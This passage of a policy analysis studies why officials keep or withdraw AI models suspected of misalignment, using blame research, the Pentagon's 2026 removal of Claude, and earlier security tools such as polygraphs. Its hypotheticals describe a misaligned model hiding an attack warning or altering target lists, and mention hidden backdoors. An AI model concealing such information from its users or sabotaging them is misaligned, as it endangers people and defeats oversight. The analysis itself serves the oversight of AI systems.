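In the argument about unequal blame, withdrawing a model counts as an action and keeping it counts as doing nothing. In most vaccine experiments, doing nothing also leaves things as they are, so it is unclear whether people prefer inaction or the status quo. Ritov and Baron, in *Status-quo and omission biases*, tested these separately with situations that would change unless someone acted. People preferred not to act, even when this meant accepting the change. They also reacted more strongly to a bad result if an action had caused it, including an action that kept things as they were.

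This gives some support to the proposal that permission to use a suspect model should lapse unless an official renews it. But if colleagues know the official could have renewed it with a signature, they may see a lapse as a decision to withdraw the model rather than as inaction.

Even under today's rules, people might see the two choices differently than the argument assumes. Participants in the 1990 study accepted about 7 deaths in 10,000 if the vaccine sometimes failed to work, compared with 5.5 if it killed through side effects. A missed attack after a withdrawal resembles a failure to protect, because terrorists caused the deaths and the official only removed a defense. Harm from a misaligned model is more like a side effect, because the agency's own tool caused it. On this view, an official might get more blame for keeping the model, provided someone discovered what it had done.

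The official's job could also change how people judge inaction. Ritov and Baron noted that people sometimes show the opposite bias, preferring action, when the decision-maker is in a position of responsibility. An intelligence director is in such a position, but is responsible both for stopping attacks and for the agency's tools, so it is hard to say which failure the public would find less forgivable.

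Judgments can change again once people learn how the other choice would have turned out. Ritov and Baron (1995), in *Outcome Knowledge, Regret, and Omission Bias*, asked people about a decision to change a production process. Respondents judged the change more favorably than inaction when the decision-maker didn't know the outcome, or knew that the change had improved on the old process, but they judged it less favorably when the decision-maker learned that the rejected option would have done even better.

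Suppose an agency withdraws a model but keeps a copy. After an attack, investigators run the copy on the old messages and it finds the plot within a minute. They now know what the agency missed by withdrawing the model. If the agency had kept using the model and it had hidden a message, investigators would probably not have had a second set of results to compare. Keeping a copy for further testing is still sensible, but it makes a mistaken withdrawal easier to prove.

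Officials who act may be judged more favorably if they turn out to be right. Baron and Ritov, in *Reference points and omission bias*, found that people always judged an action more harshly than an omission when each led to the worse outcome. When the outcome was the better one, the difference shrank or reversed. An official who could prove that a withdrawal had prevented a disaster might therefore get more credit than someone who had avoided the same disaster by luck, but such proof would be rare with present methods.

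### Votes for prevention

Officials would have less reason to fear withdrawing a model if they expected credit for preventing harm. The best-known evidence against expecting such credit is Healy and Malhotra's study of about 3,100 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. If disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. They estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes, even when the government finished the work within a single presidential term.

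Federal spending was just as lopsided, averaging about $3 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told the researchers that relief had become a higher priority partly because critics had attacked the government for failing to help victims of disasters such as Hurricane Andrew. This is an example of blame changing policy, though the evidence comes from a few interviews.

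But voters may have been rewarding payments to individuals rather than relief in general. When Healy and Malhotra separated these payments from relief that helped whole communities, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Most preparedness spending also helps whole communities. An official who withdraws a dangerous model likewise protects the public without paying anyone, so the prediction that the official gets no credit may still be right, but the reason could be that the benefit is shared rather than that the harm never happened.

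Survey results are more hopeful. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* found that 69 percent of 2,932 Americans surveyed wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20 percent wanted the reverse. The researchers also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for either prevention or relief. Raising spending on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as raising it on relief.

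The survey and the election results may both be right. People in the survey read exactly what each governor had done, whereas real voters may never hear about a strengthened levee. The paper also cites research in which state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Security officials could make a similar mistake about their superiors and so withdraw too few models. They can't publicly announce a classified withdrawal, but they could explain the reasons for it to legislators with security clearances before anything goes wrong.

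### Managers who protect themselves

Some officials admit that they put their own protection first. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They called a decision defensive if a manager chose an option that protected the manager from possible bad consequences over the one that was best for the organization. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. Eighty percent reported at least one such decision, and 17 percent said that at least half were defensive.

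Managers at every level reported defensive decisions, although only 35 respondents said they were at the top level. Respondents whose work was directly influenced by elected politicians reported no more of these decisions than the rest. Defensive decisions were less common in teams that looked for the cause of a failure instead of someone to blame. The correlation was -0.31, so differences in how teams dealt with failure can account for about a tenth of the variation in defensive decisions.

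Some of the managers had protected themselves by leaving a bad arrangement in place. One wanted to avoid a conflict and kept a senior colleague despite expecting that person to harm the team. Parts of the team's services then stalled for 16 months. Another office stayed with an outside IT provider although the service was very bad, which sounds much like keeping a doubtful AI model. The researchers attributed that decision to a lack of motivation, so neither case was clearly about blame.

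Conflict with colleagues or subordinates was the most common theme (35 percent of the examples), followed by pressure from superiors (19 percent). Pressure from superiors may matter more in the Pentagon, where officials must remove obstacles to AI under the January 2026 strategy. An official who gives in to that pressure would keep a doubtful model even if the risk of blame for a failed mission was low.

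People sometimes take risks to protect themselves from blame. Artinger and colleagues give the example of investors before the 2008 financial crisis who followed everyone else in buying assets they thought were overpriced. Officials might similarly keep a model they distrust if every other agency uses it, because blame for a shared mistake is easier to bear.

The survey probably missed some defensive decisions because it relied on managers to admit to them. Each level of management passed the invitation down to the next, so managers who expected embarrassing answers could choose not to forward it. The survey also measured managers' own opinions of their choices, and a manager may be wrong about which option was best for the organization.

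A later study, *Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025), estimated that missed opportunities from defensive decisions were equivalent to 10.8 percent of annual revenue at the organization it examined, and described this as a first estimate. It also studied whether people who felt safe admitting mistakes, or who had open and honest leaders, made fewer defensive decisions. UC Riverside's *Fending for Yourself in the Workplace* (2025) cautions that the summary of *Coping with uncertainty* describes causes, but the study's hypotheses test only whether these things occur together. Fear of blame may lead to defensive decisions, but managers who make many such decisions may also make everyone in their offices fear blame.

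### What officials have to answer for

Critics of the proposed remedies worry that more accountability would only make officials more defensive. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good." When held accountable, some people defend their existing beliefs more strongly, and others adopt the views of whoever will judge them. If officials answer only to leaders who want faster deployment, they would probably find more reasons to keep a model.

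A review by Aleksovska (2019) covered 266 experiments on accountability. The effects can differ even within one workplace. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, accountability led account managers to give research more weight when predicting results, but led creative staff to give it less. It also made people more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate. Having to sign a decision to keep an AI model could likewise make an official more confident in the model without any better evidence.

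Even trained professionals can put off choosing when they have more good options. In one experiment, some physicians chose between only referring a patient to a specialist and also prescribing a medication. Others were offered a second attractive medication as well, and more of them chose the referral alone. The effect was stronger among physicians who had to defend their choice in writing and expected to discuss it later. Someone choosing between several imperfect substitutes for an AI model might similarly find it easier to keep the model for now.

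Judging officials by how they reached a decision seems to work better than judging them by how it turned out. Messier, Quick and Vandervelde (2014), in *The influence of process accountability and accounting standard type on auditor usage*, found that some auditors kept the previous year's accounting treatment even when the facts and the accounting rules had changed. Auditors who had to justify how they reached their decisions were less likely to do this.

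In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared ways to stop people from putting more resources into a failing course of action. Three worked best: making bad results less threatening, setting a minimum target in advance and requiring a change of policy if it was missed, and judging people on their decision process instead of the outcome. These are close to the proposals for tested fallbacks, triggers fixed in advance and reviews of how officials decided to keep a model. However, a suspect AI model may seem to be doing well, while a losing project's losses are visible.

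### Premises that nobody has tested directly

Some premises of the argument have much better support than others. Managers say they make worse decisions to protect themselves, and accountability changes decisions in experiments, so it is reasonable to believe that blame influences officials. The evidence that people object more to harm from action than from inaction is fair, but it comes largely from students with no career at stake, and the bias might disappear or reverse for someone with a duty to protect others. The claim that prevention earns no credit has the most support when nobody hears about the prevention.

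The experiments on drugs and vaccines could not measure how often harm from a misaligned tool would go unnoticed, although this accounted for most of the blame ratio in the example. They also did not test whether blame becomes more unequal as a mission depends more on a tool. For a senior security official who has just been warned about a working AI model, the size of the effect is unknown.

Researchers could test the central comparison by giving military officers and intelligence managers a report on an incident that killed thirty people. In one version, an official had withdrawn a suspect model and the agency then missed an attack. In the other, the official had kept the model and it had hidden a warning of the attack. Participants would judge how much blame the official deserved and whether to dismiss him or her. Their answers would give a rough ratio of blame between the two decisions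 for harm that comes to light.

A second group would decide for themselves whether to withdraw a model with a stated 10 percent chance of misalignment. Half would learn that inspectors review only failed missions, and the other half that inspectors also review decisions to keep suspect models. If both halves withdrew the model equally often, fear of blame would be a poor explanation for keeping it, and changing who is accountable for which decisions would probably have little effect.

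## The Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

The Pentagon took about seven months to withdraw a frontier model from operational use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the removal of Anthropic's Claude on February 27, 2026, and the department announced on October 5 that it had stopped using the company's products. Unlike experiments on blame, the removal provides evidence of how hard it is to drop a model that staff rely on. It is much weaker evidence of what officials would do about a suspect model, because the Pentagon removed Claude over contract terms, not signs of misalignment.

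The dispute was about what the Pentagon could use Claude for. Defense and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its limits but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept, or he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or tamper with national security systems. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's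 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these facts as undisputed.

### An order with a moving deadline

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day.

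The Pentagon therefore had to give up Claude during a war in which its analysts were using it. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported that Claude was then the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Analysts mainly used it to search large numbers of intelligence reports for patterns and summarize them. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral who works at a Washington research institute, told CBS that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, and that AI was doing work that used to take days of analysis. He did not say how much of this Claude did.

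Civilian agencies dropped Claude much faster than the Pentagon did. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended it on the day of the order. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on March 3, and the Treasury had removed all Anthropic models by the end of that week. Trump had not offered these agencies six months to stop using it, and none of them was fighting a war. Their speed shows that cutting off access is easy, but some may have done so before they knew what they would lose. As the Department of Health and Human Services moved to disable Claude, it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives."

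Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, issued detailed instructions in a memorandum dated March 6. She gave the armed forces 180 days, until September 2, to remove Anthropic's products, and contractors the same deadline for their work on defense contracts. Alper (2026) reported in *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* that Davies wanted officials to prioritize systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and ballistic missile defense. This order is sensible if the supplier might commit sabotage, but it also means that staff make the riskiest changes first, before they have practised on less important systems.

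Davies allowed exemptions "in rare and extraordinary circumstances." A unit could apply only for "mission-critical activities" that directly supported national security operations and had "no viable alternative." The unit had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, and only Davies could approve it.

These terms reversed the usual burden by requiring a unit to file its reasons for keeping Claude but not for removing it. A permission that expires unless someone renews it works in much the same way. The test was the weak point, because Davies would probably have had to rely on each unit's own account of whether it had an alternative.

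Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, told Reuters that he expected "a flurry of waiver requests," but no exemption appears to have become public by the end of November. The Pentagon may have granted some in secret. Units may also have managed without Claude, or kept using it without asking.

On April 2, Davies issued a second, almost identical memorandum that restarted the 180 days. This moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). She also left out the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk." A week earlier, a federal judge in California had temporarily blocked the orders by Trump and Hegseth, which may be why Davies rewrote her memorandum.

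The later deadline gave every unit 27 more days. A general extension like this can replace many individual exemptions, and it is easier on officials because nobody has to name a mission, write a plan or sign for a particular use. But an agency would learn more from individual exemptions about who had kept a suspect model and why.

Passing the order down took up much of the 180 days allowed for removal. The Air Force issued its own instruction, less than a page long, on May 21, seven weeks after the April memorandum. The Air Force Research Laboratory sent its contractors a formal notice seven weeks after that, on July 9. By then 98 days had passed, though some contractors had heard about the order earlier. The laboratory asked contractors to report all their uses of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them by September 1, which left a month for paperwork before the Pentagon's deadline.

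### The work around the model

Installing a different model is quick. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir called it "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The Pentagon had practice at this because Anthropic cannot update a deployed version of Claude the way a software company updates a program. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after the department and its cloud providers test it.

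Getting another company's model approved took much longer. Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. But Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported on June 8, more than three months after Hegseth's order, that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. A replacement has to pass security reviews before it can run on those systems. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office on them "takes months and months and months."

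Staff also had to disconnect Claude from each tool that used it, and then learn how its replacement fails. If Claude often confused towns with similar names, its regular users would have learned to check the names. The new model might get the names right but misread dates, which nobody would check at first. Kahn worried that people would trust the new model too much at this stage. The most experienced users had the most to relearn, because they had built the most elaborate ways of working around Claude.

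Mistakes of this kind complicate the argument about unequal blame, which assumes that harm after a withdrawal is easy to trace to it. A missed attack may be easy to trace, but if an analyst overlooks a wrong date in May, an investigator is more likely to blame the analyst or the new model than the person who ordered Claude's removal in February. Some harm from a withdrawal can therefore be nearly as hard to trace as harm from a misaligned model. In the decision model, this would reduce *a*, the share of the mission loss the official is blamed for, and bring the official's threshold for withdrawal closer to the public's.

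Many contractors also did not know where they were using Claude. A firm could depend on an Anthropic product inside a program it had bought from another company. Turner said contractors would also struggle to rule out open-source code from Anthropic. In a court brief, trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray." The associations were supporting Anthropic's case and had reason to stress the disruption, but Breaking Defense also reported that even taking an accurate inventory could be complex.

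Claude may still have been easier to remove than the next model will be. Kahn said in March that the Pentagon used it more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, had no connection to weapons and produced summaries for people to read. If an agency lets a model run a whole process on its own for two years, the staff who did that work before may have left, and installing another company's model won't bring them back.

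### Conflicting accounts of the last weeks

On September 10, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent quoted him as saying that all the work on Maven and other Palantir systems had moved "months ago."

On October 5, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products," and a spokesperson gave MeriTalk the same statement. The BBC had asked because several people had told its reporters that the department was still using Claude a week earlier. In the BBC article, which MyJoyOnline republished, these people said the department used it for research, analysis and intelligence gathering, and in military operations against Iran. They called it a critical tool for sorting through large amounts of information, and several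 said it ran inside Maven.

It is unclear whether Michael or the BBC's sources were right. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in showing that the department could manage without it, but he was in a good position to know. The BBC's sources were former officials, contractors and others familiar with the Pentagon's use of AI, and several were anonymous. Some may have been describing what they had seen earlier, since one had watched Palantir demonstrate Maven at some point during the year. The BBC did not give a separate date for Claude's last use in Maven, so Michael could be right about Maven while the sources were right about other systems. But if analysts were using Claude through Maven for strikes on Iran in late September, Michael's account was wrong by months.

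The two sides may also have been counting different things. A unit may move its official work to ChatGPT while some of its staff keep using Claude. Michael did not explain what his 90 percent figure measured. If it measured tasks or systems, the remaining 10 percent could have included the hardest and most important ones.

The BBC said it was unclear why the removal had run past late August, when Hegseth's six months ended. The April memorandum accounts for most of the delay. The department's announcement came six days after the new deadline and 220 days after Hegseth's order. The department gave no date for the last use, but if the BBC's sources were right, Claude was used for about seven months after the order.

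In a CNBC interview on November 20, Michael made it less clear whether the Pentagon had stopped using Claude entirely. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that when asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities," and not for the things that Anthropic refused to do. His answer leaves room for office work, research or cyber defense.

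Cyber defense is the most likely exception, because of Anthropic's Mythos model. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. The California court cited news reports from around April that the NSA had begun to deploy it, and one of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon employees used Mythos models throughout the dispute. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so either it had stopped using Mythos by October or the department's announcement did not cover every use.

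An official announcement cannot rule out unofficial use either. WIRED alleged in October that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal Claude agent to an unclassified Pentagon network for about two months, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* (2026). Accenture said the allegations had no merit.

When an agency withdraws a model over a contract dispute, a few weeks of continued use matter little. They would matter much more if the model were misaligned, because an agency is not protected from a model if it cannot tell whether that model is still helping to choose targets. With a log of which model produced each report, the agency could find out, and an outside inspector could verify it.

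### The effect on operations

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Claude and that the change had not hampered operations. Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, pointed out that Sankar was speaking as a military contractor whose own platform had included Claude. Palantir sells Maven and would not want customers to think that losing one supplier could disrupt the platform. Sankar may still be right, as Michael also said that the move had "been great." None of the BBC's sources described an operation that had failed because of the change, although they said that Claude had been critical and there had been concern about moving to OpenAI's tools.

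Neither Sankar nor Michael offered measurements of the loss. To estimate it, an inspector could have analysts review the same old intelligence reports with Claude and with its replacement, then compare how many threats they found and how long they took. Records from before and after the change would be less useful, because the Iran campaign began at the same time and altered the work.

If Sankar is right, the mission loss from withdrawal, L, was small for a removal that took seven months, with several rival companies competing to supply a substitute. L could have been much larger if the Pentagon had switched Claude off on February 28, when it had no other frontier model on its classified systems. Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it, we don't want it," but he allowed six months for the removal, which suggests that he or his advisers thought the Pentagon still needed it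 for a while.

The difference between the two kinds of withdrawal matters because an agency that suspected misalignment could not safely wait. For example, if a misaligned model would do 100 units of harm over a year at a steady rate, it would do about 60 if the agency kept using it until the last of 220 days. If an immediate withdrawal lost 1 unit of mission value and a gradual one lost 0.1, the immediate withdrawal would avoid those 60 units of harm for an extra mission loss of 0.9. It is therefore better when the probability of misalignment is above 0.9/60, or 1.5 percent. At 10 percent, the public would lose 1 unit on average from an immediate withdrawal and 6.1 from a gradual one.

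If the work moved to other models evenly over the period, only about 30 units of harm would occur, and the threshold would be 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why seven months could be reasonable for a dispute over terms and far too long for a model that might be working against its users.

### The evidence that one court accepted

Some of the reasons for the removal were given only after the decision. According to the California court, the department had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced the ban. On that date Michael wrote a four-page memorandum warning that the department would be operating a "black box" that "could contain hidden biases or backdoors." This resembles the general worry about unverified models. But the government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other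 black-box model, and the models that replaced it are also black boxes.

Hegseth had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, so two courts reviewed the matter. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld one designation 2-1. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after deployment. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The court also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems, and the company's stated concerns about the government's AI strategy.

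The first point is very weak evidence about Claude in particular, because every developer trains its own models and can supply new versions, whether or not it plans sabotage. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the point does not change the probability of sabotage. The court was deciding whether Hegseth had stayed within his legal authority, not estimating that probability, and in its view weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility.

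Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In August the California court had struck down the other designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing it.

The Washington ruling may not be final. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

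Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon will not have to resume using Claude. The California court, which ruled against the government on most points, wrote that the department was free to choose its AI supplier. An official who stops using a model because it may be misaligned therefore doesn't need to prove sabotage or designate anyone a risk. Officials would have a poor reason for keeping a suspect model if they did so for fear of losing in court, although a supplier could still sue over a cancelled contract or damage to its reputation.

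The legal dispute also concerned a danger other than misalignment. Eric Hamilton, a government lawyer, said the worry was that Anthropic would object to what the department was doing and "manipulate the software," according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. In that case, people at the company would be using the model to pursue their own aims, whereas a cooperative, patriotic supplier could sell a misaligned model without knowing it. The appeals court read the law as depending "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," in the words of the company's petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. That law might not cover a flaw that nobody introduced on purpose.

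### Blame when the order comes from the top

The appeals court, in its April 8 order, named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). Nobody in the department had to weigh a warning about Claude's aims or decide how much evidence of misalignment was enough. The episode therefore cannot show whether officials demand too much evidence, and the seven months do not prove that the Pentagon would protect a dangerous model.

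The removal shows that a great mission need does not always prevent a withdrawal. Hegseth told Anthropic's representatives in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities," and three days later he ordered its removal. He also told them he had many other vendors to choose from, so he may have expected the loss to be small. He may instead have thought that control over the terms was worth a large loss. Either way, leaders who badly wanted a model gone got most or all of the department to stop using it during a war.

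Trump and Hegseth had political reasons to remove Claude that would be absent in a case of misalignment. They could present the removal as a victory over a company that, in Trump's words, was trying to "STRONG-ARM the Department of War." Quietly withdrawing a popular model on uncertain technical evidence would bring no such credit, and might embarrass the leaders who had promoted it.

The order also changed how much blame lower officials risked for each choice. An authorizing official who removed Claude in April was obeying the president, so few people would have blamed that official if a mission had then failed. One who kept it without an exemption would have been defying the president. In the decision model, these officials' share of the blame for a mission failure after removing Claude (a) was close to zero, and their share of the blame for harm after keeping it (k) was higher than usual.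 This is the reverse of the situation described in the argument about unequal blame.

Fear of blame for removing Claude is therefore unlikely to explain much of the delay. Most of the seven months were probably due to the ordinary difficulties of changing tools in a large department, including security reviews, retraining, contractors' inventories and the slow passage of orders. Some commanders may still have kept using Claude because they would be held responsible for a failed mission whatever the president had ordered, and the BBC's sources suggest that some people did keep using it.

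A withdrawal could take less than seven months. The Pentagon was given six months, later extended, and people often use the time they are given. Civilian agencies cut off access within days. If it had had evidence that Claude was altering target lists, the Pentagon could presumably have done the same and accepted the loss. A withdrawal could also take longer than seven months if an official acted alone, without a presidential order to make contractors and other units move quickly.

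The substitutes also had to meet a lower standard than they would have if the concern had been misalignment. The Pentagon needed models that worked and whose makers would accept its terms, and even the terms may not differ much. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon had removed Claude because it suspected the model of having hidden aims, it would have had the same reason to doubt ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok.

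On the day of the order, Trump also wrote that Anthropic's selfishness was "putting AMERICAN LIVES at risk," so if soldiers had later died because they lacked Claude, the administration could have blamed the company. An official who withdraws a misaligned model made by a cooperative supplier would have no such company to blame and would have to defend the decision with evidence that might never become conclusive.

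## Four earlier security tools that came under doubt

Security officials had to decide what to do about tools of doubtful value long before they used frontier models. In the United States, official reviewers have questioned lie-detector screening at nuclear laboratories, behavior detection at airports, the bulk collection of telephone records, and a network of microphones meant to detect gunfire in Chicago. In each case, the tool's operators said they needed it to keep the public safe, but the reviewers found little evidence that it worked.

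### Polygraph screening

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and sweating while someone answers questions, and an examiner infers from the charts whether the person is lying. Investigators use it when asking about a particular event, such as a missing file. Agencies also use it to screen people in sensitive jobs by asking them general questions about spying.

The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, began polygraph screening in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* recounts that critics had for years accused the department of lax security. The department first tested about 800 people, and Congress then extended the program to 13,000. When Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that testing 800 would be enough, Congress added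 still more people.

The department also paid for a scientific review, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). The review considered a hypothetical case in which 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test more accurate than the evidence supported. If examiners set the test to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees would also fail, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. If examiners failed only the clearest cases, 39 loyal employees would fail, but 8 of the 10 spies would pass.

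These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of about 5 for failing the first version and 51 for failing the second. Spies are so rare that someone who fails the second version still has only about a 5 percent chance of being one. Passing the second version lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000.

The committee concluded that the polygraph's accuracy was "insufficient to justify reliance on its use in employee security screening." It also warned that spies might learn to beat the test and that too much faith in it could lead agencies to relax other precautions. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow (Stars and Stripes, 2025). But the committee thought screening might deter some spies and prompt others to confess, and it found no other technique ready to replace the polygraph.

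The Energy Department responded in April 2003, a few weeks after the United States invaded Iraq, by proposing in its *Polygraph Examination Regulations* (2003) to keep screening. The department conceded that the test was far from perfect but said it would identify some people who should not see nuclear secrets. It also argued that Congress had told it to minimize leaks, whereas the scientists had been free to weigh leaks against morale and civil liberties. These arguments are reasonable, since one spy in a weapons laboratory could do enormous harm.

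Another of the officials' reasons is closer to fear of blame. At a time of war over weapons of mass destruction, they wrote, nothing the department did should be "susceptible to misinterpretation as a relaxation of controls." That reasoning would justify keeping a test even if it caught nobody. The officials may have been thinking of foreign spies, who might take more risks if controls seemed looser. But Congress had already forced the department to test more people than its secretary wanted, so they also had reason to worry about how cutting back on testing would look in Washington.

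Five months later, the deputy energy secretary, McSlarrow (2003), offered a better defense in *Department of Energy Polygraph Policy*. He compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip. Investigators look into such tips even though many are wrong, but they don't treat them as proof. He told senators that screening at other agencies had exposed applicants sent by foreign governments and had led employees to admit passing on secrets. Outsiders could not check these claims because he had relied partly on classified summaries.

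The comparison with tips works only if the follow-up investigation can tell spies from loyal employees. When doctors screen for a rare disease with an imperfect test, they usually have a more accurate second test for patients who test positive. The National Research Council pointed out that no such test exists for people who fail a polygraph. In its first example, investigators would have to look into about 200 people for each spy they might find.

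McSlarrow recommended reducing the number of people subject to mandatory polygraph screening from potentially more than 20,000 to about 4,500. The final rule, the Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006), went further and ended general screening done without a specific cause. The department kept random tests and tests prompted by a suspicious foreign contact or a particular incident, and expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007. It kept these tests partly because officials believed the law required them to have a polygraph program.

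False alarms harmed loyal employees, and no official appears to have lost a job over the decision to keep screening. But these employees had influential defenders. Two of the three weapons laboratories are in New Mexico, and both of the state's senators, Pete Domenici and Jeff Bingaman, sat on the committee that oversaw the department. Domenici called the system an affront, and Bingaman said that false confidence in the polygraph could be "the real danger to national security." Their criticism made officials less comfortable keeping the program as it was, much as AIDS activists had made drug regulators less comfortable with delay.

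Other agencies kept using the polygraph. The Federation of American Scientists cited a Justice Department report that three law enforcement agencies had tested about 28,000 job applicants from fiscal 2002 through 2005. The Philadelphia Inquirer (October 2025) described a draft Pentagon plan for random tests. Political Wire's *Pentagon Expands Leak Hunt with Polygraphs* (2026) relays a New York Times report that investigators tested roughly 50 members of the military's Joint Staff over leaks to journalists. The scientific case against screening applies fully to random tests but less to a leak inquiry, because examiners can ask about a known event.

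### Behavior detection at airports

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, trained officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers sent passengers who showed enough of these signs for extra screening, and sometimes called the police. The TSA tried the method at several New England airports in 2003 and 2004, but to test only whether airports could run it. It began the national program in fiscal 2007 without checking whether the method could pick out dangerous passengers. By fiscal 2012, about 3,000 officers were working at 176 airports, and the program cost roughly $200 million a year.

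In May 2010, the GAO, Congress's auditor, criticized the method's lack of scientific support. From 2004 to 2008, officers had picked out about 152,000 of some 2 billion passengers, which led to about 1,100 arrests. The most common reason was being in the country illegally, and none of the arrests was for terrorism. This left the TSA without any clear success to point to, but it does not prove that the method failed, because there may have been few terrorists to find.

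GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) reviewed research covering more than 400 studies and found that people who judge deception from behavior do no better than chance, or only slightly better. GAO interviewed 25 of the TSA's behavior detection officers, and 21 said some of the signs they looked for were subjective. Officers at some airports also picked out passengers much more often than officers at others. GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding for behavior detection until it had valid evidence for the signs.

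The Department of Homeland Security refused and disputed the auditors' analysis. Its own study, published in 2011, had found that the method identified more "high-risk" passengers than random selection did. But the officers in the study knew which passengers had been chosen at random, so they may have examined the others more thoroughly. The researchers also added 18 airports more than seven months after the study began, when passengers and traffic may have been different. Even a perfect study of this kind would have shown mainly that officers could find people with offenses such as carrying forged documents, who are far more common than terrorists.

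John Pistole, who ran the TSA, told a House subcommittee that cutting the behavior detection program would remove a layer of security and lead to longer lines and more pat-downs. This argument from mission need assumes that the program was useful. If officers chose people no better than chance, the agency could have reassigned those officers at once without losing any security.

In March 2015 Congress withheld $25 million from the TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted evidence. The TSA sent a report that August and later cut its list of suspicious signs from 94 to 36. In 2017 it gave GAO 178 sources to support the new list. GAO found that 175 provided no valid evidence for particular signs, and that the other three supported only 8 of the 36.

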